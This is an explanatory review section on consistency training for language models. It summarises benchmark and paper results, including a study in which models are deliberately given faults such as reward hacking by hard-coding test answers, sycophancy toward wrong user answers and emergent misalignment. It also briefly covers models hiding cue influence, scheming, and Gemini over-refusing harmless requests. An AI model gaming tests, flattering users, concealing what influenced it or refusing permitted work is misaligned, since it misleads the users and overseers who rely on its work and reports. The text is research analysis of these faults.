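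### Better rankings from more consistent judges

Some programs use a language model to compare pairs of items and then combine the answers into a ranking. One of them, PairS, makes fewer comparisons by assuming that the model's preferences are transitive. If the model prefers A to B and B to C, PairS ranks A above C without comparing the two. But if the model would have preferred C to A, the ranking depends on which pairs PairS happened to compare.

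Liu and colleagues tested this with models trained to rank search passages. The last two columns show how closely the resulting rankings matched the reference rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the last column, they gave the model each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, which takes twice as many model calls.

| Training data | Pairs judged correctly | Transitivity | Commutativity | Match, one order | Match, both orders |
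|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 74.2% | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.221 |
| Noisy comparisons | 74.7% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 0.581 | 0.603 |
| Repaired comparisons | 75.0% | 91.3% | 85.9% | 0.610 | 0.626 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the two models judged single pairs about equally well. The model trained on repaired data produced better rankings, and it gained slightly less from being asked about each pair in both orders. This suggests that consistency helps beyond its effect on accuracy, although the improvement is small. The reference rankings came from GPT-3.5-turbo, so matching them more closely doesn't necessarily mean producing rankings that people would prefer.

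A comparison of five models without consistency training is less convincing. Phi-3-mini produced slightly better rankings than GPT-3.5 despite judging pairs slightly less accurately, which the paper attributes to Phi-3-mini's higher transitivity. But Mistral-7B had higher transitivity than either and produced the worst rankings of the five.

### Agents that do the same task in different words

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* measured how rewording problems affects seven models, without training them. The models, which the paper calls agents, only wrote solutions to 19 science and mathematics problems. Each problem had eight versions, including the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts in a different order and one set in a business context.

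The study scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution, using numerical representations of the two texts. It counted a response as stable if rewording changed the score by less than 0.05. This doesn't show whether the final answer stayed the same, because two solutions can use similar words and reach different numbers. Each model also answered each version only once, with random sampling, so some of the differences would probably have appeared without rewording.

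By this measure, the most stable model was Qwen3-30B-A3B at 79.6% and the least stable was gpt-oss-20b at 27.0%. The paper concludes that larger models are more fragile, but its own stability rates support this in only one of three families:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% | 64.5% |

However, the larger model in both the Qwen3 and Hermes families was less stable when measured by the average size of the change, so the evidence doesn't show a general effect of model size. Every model did worse when the problem included a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception. The study treats this version as a control because the addition can change the problem's meaning, so a changed solution doesn't necessarily indicate instability.

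*ReliabilityBench* comes closer to measuring decisions because its agents use tools and it compares end states. In one task, an agent must book a passenger on the cheapest flight from London to Paris. The test checks whether the passenger has a confirmed booking on the $300 flight instead of the $500 one.

The benchmark tested two agent designs on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from 2024, the agents succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original instructions and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with instructions that included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections. Half of the runs in each set also included simulated faults such as timeouts. GPT-4o did about as well.

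*ReliabilityBench* also reports the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of several runs. One agent design completed 87.5% of travel tasks in a single run, but only 75% in both of two runs. This measure depends on both stability and ability, so an agent that always fails scores 0, whereas it would score 1 on the measure by Rabanser and colleagues.

The study has a single author, covers few tasks, and didn't involve training any models. Its end-state rule could serve as a training reward because a program can check the result without judging any text, but the study didn't test this.

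### Borderline decisions flip more often

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models change their decisions when a question is restated without changing its meaning. This study also measured stability without training the models. Four models had to decide whether a fixed procedure could check a condition in a rule or whether checking it required judgement. For example, a short program can check whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three business days, but deciding whether the conflict was "material" requires judgement.

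Rhodes called a condition borderline if the four models disagreed about it and clear if they all agreed. He then restated the conditions in two ways. A language model wrote paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning, and fixed templates put neutral wording around each condition. The table shows how often each model contradicted its original label on at least one restatement.

| Model | Paraphrases, borderline | Paraphrases, clear | Templates, borderline | Templates, clear |
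|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

Claude Opus flipped far more often on borderline conditions than on clear ones with both kinds of restatement. GPT-4o showed this difference clearly only with templates, and Claude Sonnet only with paraphrases. Llama showed no clear difference with paraphrases, and with templates it flipped more often on clear conditions. All four are older models, so the results may not hold for current ones.

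A model could give the same answer on repeated runs and still change it when the question was reworded. When Rhodes repeated identical questions months later, the three models that had not been updated gave the same label 97% to 99% of the time. The comparison with rewording is uneven, because the repeated questions included clear conditions and each restated condition had several chances to flip. Still, a tester who only reran the same prompt would have missed most of GPT-4o's flips.

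A small change in probability can flip a borderline decision. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) proposes measuring how far a model's output probabilities move when the input changes but its logic stays the same. For a yes-or-no answer, this distance is the change in the probability of "yes". A change from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the decision, while a change from 0.95 to 0.70 doesn't. Like Dragonevskiy, Højer argues that ordinary language-model training doesn't require these distances to be small.

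Consistency training can reduce flips by bringing the probabilities closer together or by moving them away from 0.5. In a borderline case, either "yes" or "no" would satisfy the consistency constraint, so a lower flip rate doesn't show that the model makes the better decision.

### Stability that ignores real differences

The main objection to training for stability is that a model can become stable by ignoring differences that matter. For example, a model that rejects every loan application never changes its decision. In a milder case, GPT-4o labelled most conditions in Rhodes's test as matters of judgement, and Rhodes attributes its apparent stability under paraphrase to this.

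Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this problem in networks that read handwritten digits. They distinguish two kinds of error after a small change to an image:

- **Excessive sensitivity:** the correct label stays the same, but the network's prediction changes.
- **Excessive invariance:** the correct label changes, but the network's prediction stays the same.

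In one example, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but an excessively invariant network still classifies it as a 3.

Researchers often try to prevent excessive sensitivity by requiring the same prediction for every image within a fixed distance of a training image. Fischer and colleagues used DL2 to train networks on photographs with this kind of rule. The rule is valid only if no image within that distance shows something else.

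Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was proven to keep predicting the original, correct label for 87% of test images as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered images within this limit, trying to make people see a different digit. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand, the latter being about the rate of random guessing. People gave a new label to 88% of the hand-altered images, so a network that never changed its prediction would agree with them on only about 12%.

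Although the guarantee held, the constraint was wrong, and networks that were more robust to small changes disagreed with people more often on the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance, one that always places images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, a program could classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

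Paraphrase constraints have a similar weakness, because changing a few words can change the right decision, just as changing 20 pixels can turn one digit into another. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to refuse disguised harmful requests, it also began refusing many harmless requests that looked similar.

### Testing for changes that should happen

The best reply to this objection is to pair each change that should leave the decision alone with one that must alter it. In the flight example, rewording the request should lead to the same booking, while changing the date should lead to a different one. The two results need separate scores:

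| Model | Flips when the wording changes | Changes when the facts require it |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 0% |
| Chooses between two answers at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always decides correctly | 0% | 100% |

A low flip rate can't distinguish the first model from the last, but the second score can.

Liu and colleagues' negation test already has this form, since the answer must change when "better" becomes "worse". Their results also show why such a test is necessary. Training on repaired comparisons raised transitivity and commutativity but left negation invariance at about 61%, so reporting only the first two scores would have made the model look much more dependable than it was. Adding negated questions to the training data raised negation invariance to 88%, with almost no loss on the other scores. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that adding suitably altered images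 to the training data may reduce both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance.

Rhodes requires both properties of the small programs that he uses to check an agent's actions. A program must usually give the same result when someone rewords the record, and at least one change in the facts must alter that result. For the three-day disclosure rule, moving the disclosure from the second business day to the fifth should change the result from a pass to a failure. Requiring only one such change excludes programs that always give the same result, but not programs that ignore most of the relevant facts. A stricter test would change each relevant fact in turn.

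These tests still depend on someone knowing which changes should alter the decision. A higher income might not be enough to justify approving a loan, so an unchanged decision could be correct. The right answer is clearest when a written rule sets a threshold and the altered fact crosses it.

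## Can consistency training strengthen unwanted behaviour?

Consistency training can strengthen unwanted behaviour, at least in models that already misbehave. Many consistency methods train a language model on its own outputs, so training can reinforce any bad habit in those outputs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave open models one of four faults, applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault before and after. Two faults usually became less common, sycophancy usually did not, and the fourth showed no clear trend.

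### Giving models a fault on purpose

The first step was to fine-tune a model on examples that induce a fault. The second was to apply a consistency method to new prompts, which usually produced training targets from the faulty model's own answers. The third was to train the model on the result and measure the fault again.

| Fault | Training examples | Test | Average rate before consistency training |
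|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task) | Gaming the scoring of harmless tasks | 24 tasks, some with code tests whose answers the model can hard-code | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after narrow training) | Risky financial advice | Open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews where mentions of ambiance go with good ratings | Reviews that break this pattern | 40.3% |
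| Sycophancy | About 20 problems on greatest common divisors, in which the user's answers are right | Similar problems in which the user's answer is wrong | 77.6% |

Five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters each received every fault five times, with different random seeds. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models received each fault once, for a total of 108 faulty models. The paper reports 602 runs, but its results tables contain 682, apparently because the total counts 80 runs for two methods combined, while the tables list 80 for each.

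The seven methods were:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Samples three answers and keeps the one the model finds most probable per token |
| Diverse decoding | Generates three answers by different procedures and keeps the one a separate ranking model prefers |
| Multi-view consistency | Keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in at least one of two other formats |
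| Self-refinement | Has the model revise its draft and keeps the revision |
| Self-rewarding | Has the model score its answer from 0 to 5 and trains it on the answer with the score attached |
| Bias-augmented training | Matches the model's outputs on a prompt with a cue to its outputs without the cue |
| Activation training | Does the same for the model's internal activations |

### Less reward hacking, more sycophancy

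Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani use sign consistency, the share of runs in which the fault became less common, as their main measure. If a method had no systematic effect, the share should be about 50%. A run with no change counts as a failure to improve, so a share of 25% means that the fault became more common in at most 75% of runs.

The table gives sign consistency for all seven methods together, then for activation and bias-augmented training separately, with the average change in percentage points.

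| Fault | All methods | Activation | Change | Bias-augmented | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% | −55.2 | 95% | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 30% | +9.5 | 70% | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% | +18.8 | 35% | +10.0 |

The sycophancy result for bias-augmented training is uncertain because 7 of its 20 runs improved, a split that chance could easily produce. Of the 28 combinations of method and fault, six remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Four are the large reductions in the first two rows, and the other two are the sycophancy results for activation training and self-confidence. The tests overstate the evidence even for these six, because they treat runs that share a starting model as independent.

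The large reductions may also partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that can no longer do a task may also be unable to game it. After activation and bias-augmented training, the models scored 28% and 26% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. With the other five methods they scored about 52%. These exam scores are doubtful, because the same 482 runs average 52% in one of the paper's tables and about 33% in another. In the earlier experiments by Irpan and colleagues, the same two kinds of training lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score by less than three points.

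### When picking the best answer makes things worse

Africa and Mani also prove when choosing among a model's answers will reinforce a fault. Suppose a method samples k answers to a prompt independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Let

η(s) = P(the answer shows the fault | its score is s)

The highest-scoring of several candidate answers tends to have a higher score than an answer picked at random. So if the probability of the fault never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer shows the fault at least as often as a random one would, and adding candidates can't lower that rate. If the probability never rises with the score, choosing the highest-scoring answer can't make the fault more common.

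For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A random answer is sycophantic half the time. The best of three has a high score unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight, so its chance of being sycophantic is

7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40% = 57.5%

More candidates bring this closer to 60% but never above it. Developers can estimate η before training by scoring a sample of answers and checking them for the fault.

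### Why selection is probably not the main cause

The paper's measurements suggest that this mechanism explains little of what happened. When Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score, the rate of misbehaviour usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between groups. For reward hacking in the 70B instruction-tuned model, for example, it ranged from 47% to 56%. With differences this small, choosing answers by score can't change the rate of misbehaviour by more than a few points, yet diverse decoding reduced reward hacking in the smaller models by 27.7 points on average.

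Reward hacking also fell less when there were more candidates. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using a single candidate, which leaves nothing to choose from, reduced reward hacking by 17.1% with self-confidence, 14.6% with diverse decoding and 22.0% with self-rewarding. With 16 candidates, the reductions were 9.8%, 9.8% and 7.3%.

Africa and Mani therefore favour another explanation, distributional shift. The training targets as a whole differ from the answers the model would normally give, whichever candidate the method picks. They define the size of this shift as the average over prompts x of

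KL(Q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))

where Q is the distribution of training targets and P is the faulty model's own distribution of answers. They support this explanation mainly by ruling out selection, and they describe a full causal account as an open problem.

In another experiment, the results depended on the source of the targets. Replacing half of them with answers from an 8B Llama model without the fault increased the reduction in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39.0%. Replacing half with answers from a stronger 70B model shrank the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. The paper offers several possible reasons but doesn't test them. The size of these effects is also unclear, because the paper defines changes in percentage points but gives a starting rate of 22.8% for these tests, which can't fall by 39 points.

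### Training on plain self-generated answers

A control experiment separated the effect of the consistency methods from that of more training. The model generated one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and was then trained on those answers without scoring, filtering or revision. The table shows average changes in percentage points for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters.

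| Training | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-generated answers | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |

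Plain self-training, the control, reduced reward hacking more than three of the five consistency methods did. Further training on a model's own answers may therefore be enough to weaken a recently induced fault. Sycophancy barely changed in the control but rose under four of the five methods, so Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection caused the increase.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the flat curves, which also appeared for sycophancy. "Selection" is also a loose description of the methods. The two that raised sycophancy most, self-refinement and self-rewarding, did not choose between candidates in these experiments. Diverse decoding did, and its average sycophancy fell slightly.

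Comparison with the control gives only weak evidence that consistency training increases sycophancy. Sycophancy decreased in only 30% of the control's runs, and in matched comparisons only multi-view consistency produced significantly more sycophancy than the control (p = 0.042, before any correction for testing five methods). Most of the methods also sampled answers at random, while the control did not, so the sampling could explain the difference. Self-refinement is a partial exception because it starts from the same kind of draft as the control, which suggests that the revision step contributes.

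In a further test, an independent reward model, trained to rate answers, chose among the candidates. Only 2 of 20 runs reduced sycophancy, though the average increase was small, at 1.5 points. Developers often use this kind of selection after a model's initial training, so the problem may not be limited to methods in which a model evaluates its own answers.

### The starting model matters

Irpan and colleagues found that bias-augmented and activation training reduced sycophancy, the opposite of the result here. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan's models mostly answered well when the prompt had no misleading cue, so those answers were good training targets. The models that had deliberately been made sycophantic often produced targets that were already sycophantic.

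However, the starting models may not fully explain the increase. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The prompt with a cue adds the user's wrong answer, 14. Training may also have damaged the model's arithmetic, leaving it less able to correct the user. The low exam scores are consistent with this, but the experiments don't test it.

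The starting model also mattered for the five methods that generate training targets. On average, they raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani attribute this difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, but comparing two versions of one model can't show which part of the later training was responsible. The average increase across all five models was 4.1 points, and the base version accounts for nearly all of it, since the average increase for the other three models works out to only about 0.3 points.

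Later work on ordinary aligned models fits the same pattern. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-policy consistency training, in which a model learns from answers it writes during training, made such models safer with little loss of ability.

Starting with a well-behaved model does not guarantee that it will stay well-behaved. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), a safe model learned to match the predictions it makes when its prompt includes an additional harmless cue. The trained model then served as the teacher for the next round. Over successive rounds, the model became more likely to answer harmful requests, even though the training text consisted of its own safe answers. The method resembles consistency training between prompts,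 but its repeated rounds let small changes accumulate.

### Larger models, judges and deception

Whether consistency training increases or decreases a behaviour can also depend on model size. In ten runs on 70B models, reward hacking rose by an average of 23.0 points, and no run reduced it. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, by an average of 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may game scores more coherently, so reward hacking survives consistency training. They call these results exploratory because they used only one seed per setting.

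They similarly explain the difference between faults in smaller models by saying that reward hacking is brittle and varied, while agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works everywhere. As evidence, they report that the answers of an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this comparison between models doesn't directly show how stable either fault is within one model.

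All four faults were artificial, and the sycophancy test covered only one kind of maths problem. Faults that develop during ordinary training may respond differently. Language models judged many of the answers, including those in the sycophancy test, and may have made mistakes. The experiments didn't test deception or scheming, in which a model hides its aims. Africa and Mani expect scheming to be a coherent fault, the kind that, by their account, consistency training could amplify.

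On StrongREJECT, a broader safety test that measures how much a model helps with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training. The result is ambiguous because the paper's main text describes it as an increase in harmful help, while a passage in the appendix describes it as an improvement in safety.

### Follow-up work and precautions

Later studies have mostly examined other faults. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that bias-augmented training reduced four further kinds of misbehaviour, and that training only on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. Methods that match internal activations did worse in a test of expressed frustration over long conversations, where they also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*,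 Gautam and Shah applied bias-augmented training to a problem with inoculation prompting, which asks for a bad trait during training so that the model won't show it otherwise. The trait can return when a prompt resembles the training prompts, and consistency training reduced this effect. Africa took part in both projects, so they aren't independent checks of his earlier results.

Training a model to match whole answers may also teach it to hide what influenced it. An answer to a prompt without a cue doesn't mention the cue, so a model trained to reproduce that answer may stop mentioning the cue even when it still has an effect. Africa and Mani point to a newer method, rate matching, which requires only that a behaviour occur at the same rate across prompts and doesn't constrain the rest of the answer.

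They recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training, such as through supervised training or human feedback, and testing for unsafe behaviour both before and after consistency training. They also advise against relying on a larger number of candidates as a safeguard. The first recommendation depends on good supervised data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in open models at successive stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally added the most sycophancy.

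### Do the results apply to logical rules?

None of the seven methods enforces a logical relation between different statements, such as negation or transitivity. Multi-view, bias-augmented and activation training come closest, because they train the model to produce the same answer or internal state across versions of a prompt. Self-confidence and diverse decoding don't even require the candidates to agree. The results therefore apply most directly to methods such as majority voting and training on paired prompts, and much less to the Berlin rule or the arbitrage penalty.

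A logical rule could detect some sycophancy that checking whether samples agree would miss. Suppose one user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, and another suggests 7. A model that confirms both answers breaks the rule that two numbers have only one greatest common divisor, even if it gives each user the same reply in every sample. But the model could satisfy the rule by wrongly confirming 14 and rejecting 7, so training would still need the correct answer for some problems. Africa and Mani didn't test such rules.

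Their control does suggest a risk for any method that trains a model on its own answers, including one that uses a logical rule to choose them. Such training can change behaviour that the rule doesn't cover. For example, a rule about greatest common divisors doesn't cover risky financial advice, so a lower violation rate wouldn't show whether that advice had become more or less common.
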